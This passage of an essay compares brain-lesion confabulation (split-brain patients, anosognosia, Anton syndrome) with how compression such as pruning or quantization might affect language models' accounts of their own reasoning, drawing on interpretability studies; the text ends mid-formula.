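# What brain lesion studies of confabulation suggest about degraded AI self-reports

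## What would it mean to lose self-knowledge but keep the skill?

Some brain injuries cause confabulation, in which a person gives a false account of their own actions, memories or abilities without realizing it is false. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also produce fluent accounts of themselves, some of which are wrong. Engineers routinely damage these models, mostly to make them smaller and cheaper to run. The clinical cases offer a way to think about how such damage might affect a model's statements about itself.

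*Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, by the neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder in Scientific American, describes a man known as TN, who was blind after two strokes in 2003 injured the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. TN walked down a corridor littered with boxes and chairs and avoided every one, then insisted that he had simply walked along the hallway. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mismatch between performance and self-report in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other calculating its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it outputs a description of the school method of carrying the 1.

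Neither case is a perfect example. TN gave no explanation rather than an invented one, and Haiku had not been damaged. Still, both performed well and gave a wrong account of their performance. If injury can produce that combination in a person, compression might produce it in a model, and the model's task scores alone would not reveal it.

### Confabulation, lying, guessing and error

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) gives the example of Henry, whose memory is poor after frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he came to have four children in four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He believes both false answers and uses the second to defend the first.

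That belief separates confabulation from lying. Hirstein (2000) describes a test of it in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran offered patients with a paralysed left side either $10 for tying a shoe, which takes two hands, or $5 for screwing in a light bulb, which takes one. Patients who denied their paralysis always chose the shoe and failed, while those who acknowledged it consistently chose the bulb. Someone who was only pretending not to be paralysed would presumably have chosen the bulb too.

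A guesser, unlike a confabulator, knows that the answer is a guess. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial, describes patients who feel strongly that they are right, resist correction, and act on what they have said. Hirstein proposes an index of the tendency to confabulate, which divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong and "don't know" answers. Someone who misses four questions, three with a wrong answer and one with "I don't know", scores 0.75. The index can be applied unchanged to a language model, but it cannot distinguish a confabulator from a bold guesser, and sincerity is harder to define in a model than in Henry. For a model, sincerity has to mean something more limited, roughly that the network does not output a false account while holding the true one internally.

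Confabulation, in Bortolotti's sense, is a mistake about what produced one's own choice, whereas an ordinary error is a mistake about the world. Her illustration builds on an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the rightmost pair and then cited qualities such as softness or colour. Among the shoppers Bortolotti imagines, Sylvia picks a pair because she wrongly believes it is the brightest. She is not confabulating, because she is right about why she chose it. Roberto is confabulating, because his pair's position led him to pick it but he cites its brightness.

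Philosophers disagree about whether a confabulation must be false. Bortolotti thinks it need not be, since a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still say something true by accident. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) argues that the defect is causal, because what the person seems to remember does not depend on any record of the past event. This is a good point, but clinicians mostly use the word for false accounts, and it is less confusing to keep that usage and use separate terms for accounts that are true by luck.

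### Faithful and grounded reports

A self-report is any statement a person or model makes about their own states, abilities or reasons. Examples include "I can move my left arm" and "I'm fairly sure of that answer". A self-explanation is a self-report about why an answer or action came about.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish two virtues of a self-report. A faithful report matches what the system does. A grounded report is caused by the state it describes, so that changing the state changes the report. Suppose a second model really did add by carrying the 1, and described its method in the same words as Haiku, which it had learned from the same schoolbooks. Its report would be faithful. But if its method were replaced with Haiku's parallel paths, its words would stay the same, so the report is not grounded. Atkinson and colleagues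 call such a system a "correct confabulator". A report can also be grounded but unfaithful, like the readings of a thermometer that is always five degrees too high.

Plausibility is another property of an explanation, and the one people notice. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) stresses that an explanation can fit human intuitions without matching the mechanism. Carrying the 1, for example, is a very plausible explanation of addition.

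Atkinson and colleagues also measured the gap between a model's skill and its self-reports. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes. One character might weigh noise against price when buying a washing machine. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. After 1,000 training steps, its choices tracked the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights barely matched its own choices (0.25). By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it on self-report. The early gap arose during training, not from a lesion, but it shows that a network can apply preferences skillfully without reporting them accurately.

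### How a model answers, and then explains

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. Within each layer, components called attention heads let a position draw on information from earlier positions but not later ones. Some heads have recognisable jobs, such as linking a verb to its object, or "her" to the lawyer it refers to (Kadem and Zheng). After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text and runs again to produce the next.

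The model explains an answer using the same layers that produced it. When the user asks "How did you work that out?", the question is added to the text, and the model generates a reply one token at a time, with a new pass through the layers for each token. These passes need not repeat the steps that produced the answer.

Later passes can draw on a cache of what the attention heads computed at earlier positions, though, so traces of the original computation are within reach. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one narrow task, a model's report of where its answer came from depended on this cached state. Anthropic suggests that Haiku told its story about carrying because it had learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and had learned to do arithmetic separately, without such a guide. A self-explanation can therefore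 draw on traces of the actual computation or on general knowledge of how such explanations usually go. Damage that cut off the traces but spared the general knowledge would leave the explanation as fluent as before.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that this text is working memory, which may or may not also describe the process that produces the answer. Its example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is computed from the earlier ones. The terms 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 are all needed to compute 42, but listing them doesn't explain how 42 is computed.

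### Ways to damage a network

A lesion is damage to part of a brain or, by extension, the removal or corruption of part of an artificial neural network. Experimenters can choose where to damage a network, repeat the damage exactly and undo it, which neurologists studying strokes cannot do.

Ablation is the deliberate removal of a component, either by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average output (mean ablation). Mean ablation makes later layers less likely to receive activations that never occur in normal operation. The effects of ablation can be selective. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five attention heads that mattered most for school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Zeroing them cut scores by about 41% on those problems and about 60% on plain arithmetic, but only 1% on general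 tests. Mean ablation gave nearly the same result, while removing five random heads cut maths scores by about 6% and had little effect elsewhere. A lesion specific to self-report would need to be as selective, impairing self-report while leaving other abilities largely intact. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that self-report has no dedicated components, because networks are redundant, and removing one of two heads that do the same job changes almost nothing.

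Lesions can also be partial. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) removed a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of one weight matrix at a time, across 2,528 lesions.

Pruning and quantization are the most common forms of damage to a trained model. Pruning deletes weights, attention heads or whole layers, ideally those that matter least to the model's performance. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, which slightly corrupts all of them. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that quantization is usually the milder of the two. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) treat quantization as the counterpart of a neurological injury and ask whether models can report it. The comparison is useful but loose, because quantization affects every part of the network at once, more like a diffuse illness than a stroke. Studying it therefore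 reveals little about where in the network an ability resides.

The type of damage may affect the order in which a model's skills fail less than one would expect. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) applied seven kinds of damage to eight models. Tasks with short answers failed in nearly the same order under four quite different kinds of random damage (a median correlation of 0.90), and in largely the same order within each model under pruning and quantization. These were tests of skill, so they don't show where self-reports would come in such an order.

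Researchers can also study a network without permanently damaging it by using probes and activation patching. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. It can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching can test whether the model uses it. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the information that changed the answer. Researchers can use the same method to test whether a self-report is grounded, by patching the state the report is supposed to describe and checking whether the report changes to match.

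### Which patients resemble a competent model?

First-order performance is how well someone does a task. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage impairs one ability and spares another, and a double dissociation when the reverse pattern also occurs. Skill and self-report can each be intact or impaired, which gives four combinations.

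| | Self-report kept | Self-report lost |
|---|---|---|
| Skill kept | Healthy people at most everyday tasks | Split-brain patients explaining what the left hand did; blindsight; pure metacognitive loss |
| Skill lost | Paralysed or blind patients who know it | Anosognosia for paralysis; Anton syndrome (denial of blindness); amnesia with confabulation |

Anosognosia, the unawareness or denial of one's own neurological deficit, usually involves losing both an ability and accurate self-report, although it is the obvious label for a damaged model that reports nothing wrong. For example, a patient cannot move an arm but says that it moves. A.M., a patient described in *Facial blindsight*, could not detect a hand or a light anywhere in front of him but denied any problem with his sight. He said that a person he could hear but not see was wearing red clothes and a green hat.

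Losing the skill does not by itself cause the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who could perceive only light after strokes on both sides of his brain, but showed no sign of denying his vision loss. Five years later he had further strokes and developed Anton syndrome.

A model that lost self-knowledge but kept its skill would be more worrying than one that lost both, as patients with anosognosia do, because the second would fail its benchmarks and its engineers would catch it whatever it reported about itself. The nearest human counterparts to the first are split-brain patients, whose speaking hemisphere explains actions that the other hemisphere chose; people with blindsight, who correctly "guess" at things they report not seeing; and people with a purely metacognitive loss, whose answers are as accurate as before but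 whose confidence no longer reflects which ones are right. Even these cases fit imperfectly. TN, a patient with blindsight, could still walk around obstacles in a corridor, but tests found no remaining conscious vision, so he kept that particular skill and not his eyesight in general.

Undamaged models already show something like both mixed patterns. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a model tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Its changes helped 72% of the time, and its stated reasons held up 41% of the time. When it adjusted the settings of a neural network in training, its changes helped 60% of the time and its reasons held up 90% of the time. Together these results resemble a double dissociation, though they come from different tasks, and the explanations concerned compilers and training runs,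 not the model's own workings.

People want to rely on AI self-reports when the behaviour is hard to check directly. Atkinson and colleagues give as examples outputs too long or complicated for a person to follow, behaviour too rare to observe reliably, and claims about purely internal reasoning. Ordinary test scores help little in such cases, and compression makes them even less informative because, as Wang and Bagci point out, a model can lose particular abilities while its average score drops only slightly.

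## What do split-brain patients show about explaining an action without knowing its cause?

Callosotomy, or split-brain surgery, cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Surgeons perform it, now rarely, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading across the brain. Patients generally report feeling unchanged afterwards, and they behave normally around other people. Unusual effects appear mostly in experiments that give each hemisphere different information.

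### Showing each hemisphere something different

These experiments rely on the brain's crossed wiring. Whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at goes first to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Each hemisphere also controls the fine movements of the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech. While the corpus callosum is intact, this division matters little because information crosses between the hemispheres almost immediately. After the operation, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most patients cannot talk about it.

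*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes tests of P.S., a right-handed boy whose surgeon had cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976. P.S. sat about a metre from a screen and stared at a dot in the middle. A projector flashed a word or picture to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too short a time for his eyes to move to it.

Split-brain patients can describe a picture flashed on the right. When it is flashed on the left, they say they saw nothing, yet they can point to a matching object. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand.

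### The chicken claw and the snow scene

In the best-known trial, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux also asked P.S. to explain what he did. Gazzaniga describes the trial in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). They showed a picture of a chicken's claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to the related pictures among several in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken, to go with the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, to go with the snow.

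Both choices were correct. When the experimenters asked P.S. why he had made them, he said it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

P.S. was right that he chose the chicken because of the claw. His explanation for the shovel was false but sensible. His left hemisphere had information about a claw, a chicken and his left hand pointing at a shovel, and a chicken shed connects all three. A stranger with the same evidence might have guessed the same thing. The explanation was also ungrounded, because it did not depend on the snow scene. If a picture of a garden had led his left hand to the same shovel, he would have had no reason to answer differently.

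The reason P.S. chose the shovel was still somewhere in his brain, but the surgery had cut its main route to speech. His right hemisphere was unusually good with language, so LeDoux and colleagues could put questions to it and have him spell the answers in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When they asked what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", but in speech he said he wanted to be a draftsman.

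Patients also explain feelings and failures this way. Hirstein describes a patient who laughed when a picture of a naked woman reached only his right hemisphere. Asked why he was laughing, he said, "That's a funny machine you've got there." More recently, Bekir and colleagues asked a patient called T.J. to copy patterns with coloured cubes. She could not form even a two-by-two square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly got five of six patterns right with her left hand, which suggests that her vision was not the problem.

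### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga's explanation is that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that looks for reasons behind events, including the person's own actions. His case for it can be laid out as follows:

1. After a complete callosotomy, the reason for a left-hand action does not reach the left hemisphere.
2. Patients asked about such an action nevertheless give a prompt, relevant and false reason, and don't say "I don't know".
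3. The left hemisphere must therefore be able to build explanations from whatever evidence it has, even when the real cause is missing.
4. Cutting fibres is unlikely to create a new ability, so the same process probably operates in people with intact brains.

If this is right, ordinary self-explanations are inferences too. They are more often correct because the evidence behind them more often includes the cause.

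Generalizing from these patients to other people is the weakest step in the argument. The patients had lived with serious epilepsy, and their brains may have been unusual long before surgery. P.S. had his first severe seizures at about age two, with a focus in the left temporal lobe, which may be why his right hemisphere had so much language. Gazzaniga himself writes that his first three patients were unusual, and that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language.

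The stories alone do not show that the interpreter belongs to the left hemisphere, because the right hemisphere could not say its reasons aloud even if it also invented them. Gazzaniga therefore cites a guessing game that needs no speech. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. The best strategy is always to guess "top", which is right 80% of the time. People instead look for a pattern and guess "top" on about 80% of trials, so they are right only about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). According to Gazzaniga, the right hemisphere settles on "top", as rats do, while the left keeps looking for a pattern. This is decent evidence that the hemispheres differ in how they look for order, but predicting a light is quite different from explaining one's own behaviour.

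A more basic problem is that there is little data. The famous examples are mostly single exchanges, which show that patients can confabulate but not how often they do. T.J. made only two attempts with her right hand, and Bekir and colleagues call the episode anecdotal. New cases are also scarce. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the psychologist Yair Pinto says the patients are "rapidly decreasing in numbers".

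### How isolated is the speaking hemisphere?

Pinto's own results challenge the claim that no information crosses between the hemispheres. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in view, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech, even on trials where they felt very confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious person. If they are right, P.S. may have had more access to the snow scene than proponents of the interpreter argument assume.

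Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, replied in *Unifying control over the body* (2018) that information can reach speech by indirect routes. One is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a slight movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect. A patient called L.B. could name any digit from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but he took steadily longer for larger digits. He admitted that he was counting silently until a number "stood out". Volz and colleagues also note that either hemisphere can direct either hand in simple pointing, and that deeper brain pathways may carry rough information about location. They wanted to see response times for Pinto's spoken answers, since a delay would suggest an indirect route.

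A split-brain patient's response can also look more unified than it is. Gazzaniga and a colleague once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, which suggested that his brain had combined the two words. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper, not a tall building. Each hemisphere had contributed its own drawing, and the two were combined only on the paper.

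Researchers from both sides of the debate, including Pinto and Volz, later wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that patients can detect and locate things across the whole visual field, and that perception is more divided than responding. When patients in older studies said they saw "nothing", they may have meant that they saw something they could not identify. The reviewers could not agree on how the remaining unity arises, and they judged the evidence insufficient to say whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of a patient called DDC, suggests that unity also depends on the task. In its experiments, automatic visual processing was divided between the hemispheres, while deliberate processing seemed unified.

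The interpreter argument depends on whether the speaking hemisphere has access to the reason for a left-hand choice, not on how many conscious agents there are. Naming a digit from a short list, perhaps by counting up to it, requires much less access than explaining why one's hand chose a shovel. Still, "no access" is too strong, and "poor access, which may improve with time" fits the evidence better. Discover reports that Pinto's patients had their operations decades before the tests, and that his team acknowledged the patients' brains might have found ways to reconnect. LeDoux and colleagues published their tests of P.S. less than two years after his operation. Bekir and colleagues tested three patients between six months and three years after complete callosotomies, and all three showed the classic disconnection.

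### What people with intact brains do

If everyone has an interpreter, healthy people should also give false reasons when the real cause of a choice is hidden from them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that they do. In their experiment, 52 shoppers choosing among identical stockings picked the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

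In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon" before naming a detergent, which made them more likely to say "Tide". Across several such pairs, learning the words raised the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students rarely cited the word pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

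Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behavior using general theories about what usually causes what. They pointed out that outsiders who only hear about a situation often give the same reasons as the people in it. When this happens, the people in the situation are showing no special knowledge of their own minds. Researchers have since applied their experimental design to language models by planting hidden hints in prompts.

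In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to defend choices they had not made, an effect called choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. One man said he had chosen a woman partly because he liked earrings, although the woman he had really chosen wore none. On average, explanations of swapped choices were about as specific, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones.

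Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of Nisbett and Wilson's effects are visible only to an experimenter who compares groups of people, which no participant can do. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) offered another reading of the stocking result, in which shoppers inspect the pairs from left to right and tend to prefer the latest one when they can't tell them apart. On this reading, position affects the choice by making the last pair seem slightly better, so a shopper who says "it seemed better" is correctly reporting the immediate cause of the choice, even though she is wrong about the stockings.

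The accuracy of people's explanations also depends on when and how they are questioned. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately on thoughts they are attending to at the time, but are more likely to guess when asked "why" later. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice-blindness experiment with an interviewer who first helped participants recall, step by step, how they had chosen. These participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for those without help. At least some of the relevant information had been available to participants, but ordinary questioning had not brought it out.

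The results from healthy people make Gazzaniga's last step more plausible, since even people who haven't had surgery give false explanations. They also mean that confabulation alone is weak evidence of injury. To show that damage has made a person's or a language model's self-explanations less accurate, we need to know how often those explanations were wrong before the damage.

### What the cut removes

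In the claw trial, the surgery had removed an input to the process that produces explanations but left the process working. Nothing in P.S.'s answer indicated that an input was missing. Hirstein argues that this should not be surprising. A system needs some record of what it used to receive from a source to detect that the source has stopped sending information. Monitoring inputs is an extra ability that takes resources, so there is no reason to expect every part of the brain to have it.

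T.J.'s case shows what can happen without such monitoring. When Bekir and colleagues put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. Yet in a separate test, she accurately located touches on that hand by pointing with its thumb. She lacked access to what her left hand felt, but she reported this as an absence of feeling.

How much patients invent also depends on what they are asked. Asked what they saw on the left, they often say "nothing", which is mistaken but involves little invention. They give elaborate made-up explanations when asked about something visible, such as a pointing hand or a laugh.

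But missing information may be only part of the explanation. Hirstein and colleagues asked two split-brain patients to name objects held up either on the left, where only the right hemisphere could see them, or behind the patient's head, where neither hemisphere could. By Hirstein's index of wrong answers against "don't know" answers, the patients were roughly twice as likely to confabulate when the right hemisphere had seen the object, and they were also more confident in their answers. If confabulation came simply from a lack of information, the two conditions should have produced similar results.

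Hirstein suggests that a feeling of knowing crossed to the left hemisphere without the knowledge itself. In a somewhat similar earlier case, a patient whose right hemisphere saw a picture of Hitler could not name him but reported that the person had done something negative. A simpler possibility is that the patients could tell something was there but not what it was, as we would expect from de Haan and colleagues' review, and so felt they ought to name it. On either account, the patients were less likely to admit ignorance when they had a little information than when they had none.

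It is also hard to predict from the size of a cut how much it will disrupt. Bekir and colleagues compared their three complete callosotomy patients with B.T., whose surgeon had planned a complete cut but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. They expected B.T.'s hemispheres to share visual information but not touch or language.

In one test, researchers touched a finger on one of the patient's hands and asked him to indicate the matching place on the same hand or the other. T.J. was right 26 times out of 26 on the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 on the other. Subtracting the second proportion from the first gives a "disconnection score" of 0.87, where 0 means no disconnection and 1 means complete disconnection. B.T. got 10 out of 10 both ways, a score of 0. He showed no sign of disconnection on any other test, and could name objects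 held in his left hand.

Brain scans of the same group of patients fit these results. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients with some fibres left, and sweeping disruption only when the cut was complete. Even after complete cuts, some networks for sensation and movement still appeared integrated, according to an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

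Bekir and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold, with little visible effect until almost all the fibres are gone. If a damaged language model had a similar threshold, mild compression could leave its self-reports intact and slightly heavier compression could ruin them. But B.T. is one patient, each test had few trials, and nobody tested him in the first years after surgery. Other patients with only the rear fibres left did show some disconnection when tested within six months of surgery. B.T.'s brain had about six years to reroute its signals, whereas a pruned network doesn't change unless engineers retrain it.

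## Why do some patients deny that they are paralysed or blind?

The split-brain patient P.S. was wrong about why his hand had pointed to a shovel, but some patients are wrong about whether a hand has moved at all. They have hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body, usually after a stroke in the opposite half of the brain, and anosognosia, which means they are unaware of the paralysis. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports that such patients say they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. When they try and fail, they often still deny the paralysis or claim to have made the movement.

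In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a 27-year-old man, NS, who was still unaware of his paralysis more than a year after a head injury. When an examiner asked him to lift his left arm and leg, he strained to do it and seemed surprised by the result. He said, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but this insight did not last.

People with Anton syndrome deny that they are blind. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could recognise objects only by touch. On his fifth day in hospital, he could give his name, the hospital and the month, but he said that he could see. When shown a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. He also misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he had named it correctly. Weeks later he admitted that his vision was poor, though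 by then it had improved. His doctors could not rule out that delirium had affected some of his answers. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects while denying that she was blind and giving false descriptions of her surroundings.

Not everyone with anosognosia confabulates. *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body* lists five degrees of anosognosia for weakness on one side of the body, ranging from lack of concern, through simple unawareness, to denial with confabulation.

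### Scoring awareness

Examiners usually score awareness of paralysis by how much prompting a patient needs to acknowledge it. On the scale that Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked how they are, and 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs. They score 2 if they admit it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, and 3 if they never do. In a later interview by Anna Berti and colleagues, the examiner asks patients to touch the examiner's hand with their left hand, then asks whether they did.

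Interviews like these are quick and work with bedridden patients, but Beccherle and colleagues point out weaknesses. A patient who is aware of the paralysis may not mention it because pain bothers them more. Repeated interviews can also teach patients the expected answers. In the VATA-M, a test based on drawings, patients instead rate how well they could do eight actions that need both hands and four that need both legs. Their score is the gap between their ratings and a caregiver's. The test also includes one-handed and impossible actions to identify people whose ratings make no sense.

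Estimates of how common the condition is range from 15% to 54% depending on the method, according to Beccherle and colleagues. They also tend to fall with time since the stroke. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, cite rates after right-hemisphere strokes of 32% in the most acute phase, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, cites a fall from 44% to 20%, and adds that acute hospitals and rehabilitation units see different patients. Some of the apparent recovery could be patients learning what to say. Awareness also fluctuates, so a patient may acknowledge the paralysis and then deny it moments later.

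### Is the evidence simply missing?

A paralysed arm may send no sensations to the brain, and many of these patients also have neglect, a failure to notice or respond to things on one side, usually the left. So they might never receive the evidence that would correct them. This would make anosognosia much like the split-brain cases, in which an input disappears and nothing detects the loss.

Missing evidence of the paralysis probably contributes to denial, but it cannot be enough to cause it. In *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020), sensory loss was about as common among patients who knew they were weak or paralysed (20 of 35) as among those who did not (14 of 28), although the unaware patients' records were incomplete. Neglect was much more common in the unaware group (22 of 28, against 12 of 35). But neglect and unawareness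 can each occur without the other, and patients with both still deny their weakness when the examiner moves the limb to the right, where they can attend to it (Gainotti, 2026, *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*).

### Comparing the intended movement with the real one

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou set out a standard model of how the brain controls movement, which offers a more specific explanation. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like. A "comparator" then checks the prediction against the actual sensations. If the two differ enough, the comparator produces an error signal, and the person can notice that something went wrong. Otherwise, the person's sense of having moved follows the prediction. This is why healthy people miss small errors, which may be useful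 because it lets them adjust a movement without thinking about it.

Three groups used the model to explain anosognosia, and each put the fault in a different place.

| Account | Intention to move | Sensation from the arm | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman and colleagues | Absent, so no movement is predicted | Matches the prediction | Intact |
| Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert | Present | Missing or neglected | Has too little to compare |
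| Berti and colleagues | Present | Need not be missing | Damaged |

Heilman's version does not easily explain why some patients feel that they have moved. It also predicts that patients don't actually try to move, which one early experiment supported. When healthy people squeeze with either hand, muscles on both sides of the chest contract, but when a patient with anosognosia was asked to squeeze with his weak hand, neither side contracted. Berti and colleagues later questioned the diagnosis because he could still squeeze a little with that hand.

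Most of the other evidence suggests that patients do intend to move. NS was visibly straining. When Berti and colleagues asked another patient to reach with the paralysed left arm, a muscle on the left side of the neck contracted, as it does in a real reach. Francesca Garbarini and colleagues had patients draw lines with the good hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one. The lines came out oval, as they do when the other hand really is drawing circles. Jenkinson and colleagues asked people how they would grip a handle set at various angles. Patients predicted the right grip for the paralysed hand about 80% of the time, whether or not they were aware of the paralysis.

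The most direct test is an experiment by Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*. They studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without, using a realistic rubber hand that the patients took for their own left hand. In some trials they asked patients to move the hand. In others they said that an experimenter would move it, or gave no reason to expect movement. Then they asked whether it had moved. When the hand stayed still, the patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that it had moved if they had meant to move it than in the other trials. The patients without anosognosia never made this mistake.

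Missing evidence can't easily explain this result, since the same patients could see that the hand was still when they were not trying to move it. The result suggests that the intention to move overrode what they saw. There were only eight patients, but the comparison between conditions is useful because neglect or general confusion should have affected every condition.

In *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, Berti, Pia and colleagues (2005) studied patients with right-hemisphere damage who stubbornly denied their paralysis. The denial was associated with damage to areas that program movements, particularly two premotor areas. The researchers suggested that the brain may monitor a function using the same network that carries it out. If monitoring generally worked this way, damage would tend to impair a skill and the awareness of it together, so a system would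 be less likely to lose its self-knowledge while keeping the skill.

The comparator cannot be the whole explanation, however. It can account for a patient who says "I just moved my arm", but not for one who has fallen several times while trying to get out of bed and still says "I can walk". The second patient has no current movement to misjudge, and the falls gave ample evidence that the claim is false.

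### Failing to revise the belief

Two-factor accounts, which Martin Davies, Max Coltheart and others developed for delusions in general, are meant to deal with this problem. In these accounts, one fault produces the false belief or removes the signal that would prevent it, and a separate fault stops the person from rejecting the belief when other evidence contradicts it. Someone with only the first fault would be misled initially but could work out the truth from falls, failed attempts and what the doctors say.

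The man in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* fits this pattern, because he began to deny his blindness only after his later strokes. Those strokes may have damaged whatever had let him recognise it. But they also caused a new and sudden loss of vision, so the case is only suggestive.

Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, tested belief revision in 26 paralysed patients, 11 of whom had anosognosia. Each patient predicted, from 0 to 10, how well they could do something that takes two hands, such as putting on gloves. They then tried it for up to a minute, rated the attempt, and immediately made the same prediction again. They did this once with an object on their left and once with a different object on their right.

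The patients with anosognosia began with unrealistically high predictions. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed, wherever the object was. When they then made a new prediction, most kept their estimate low if the object had been on the right. If it had been on the left, the side that neglect affects, most raised their estimate again, and only three stuck to what they had just observed. So they could notice a failure but not take it into account when they made a new prediction a moment later.

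Kirsch and colleagues described the revision with a simple formula:

new prediction = old prediction + *w* × (rating of the attempt − old prediction)

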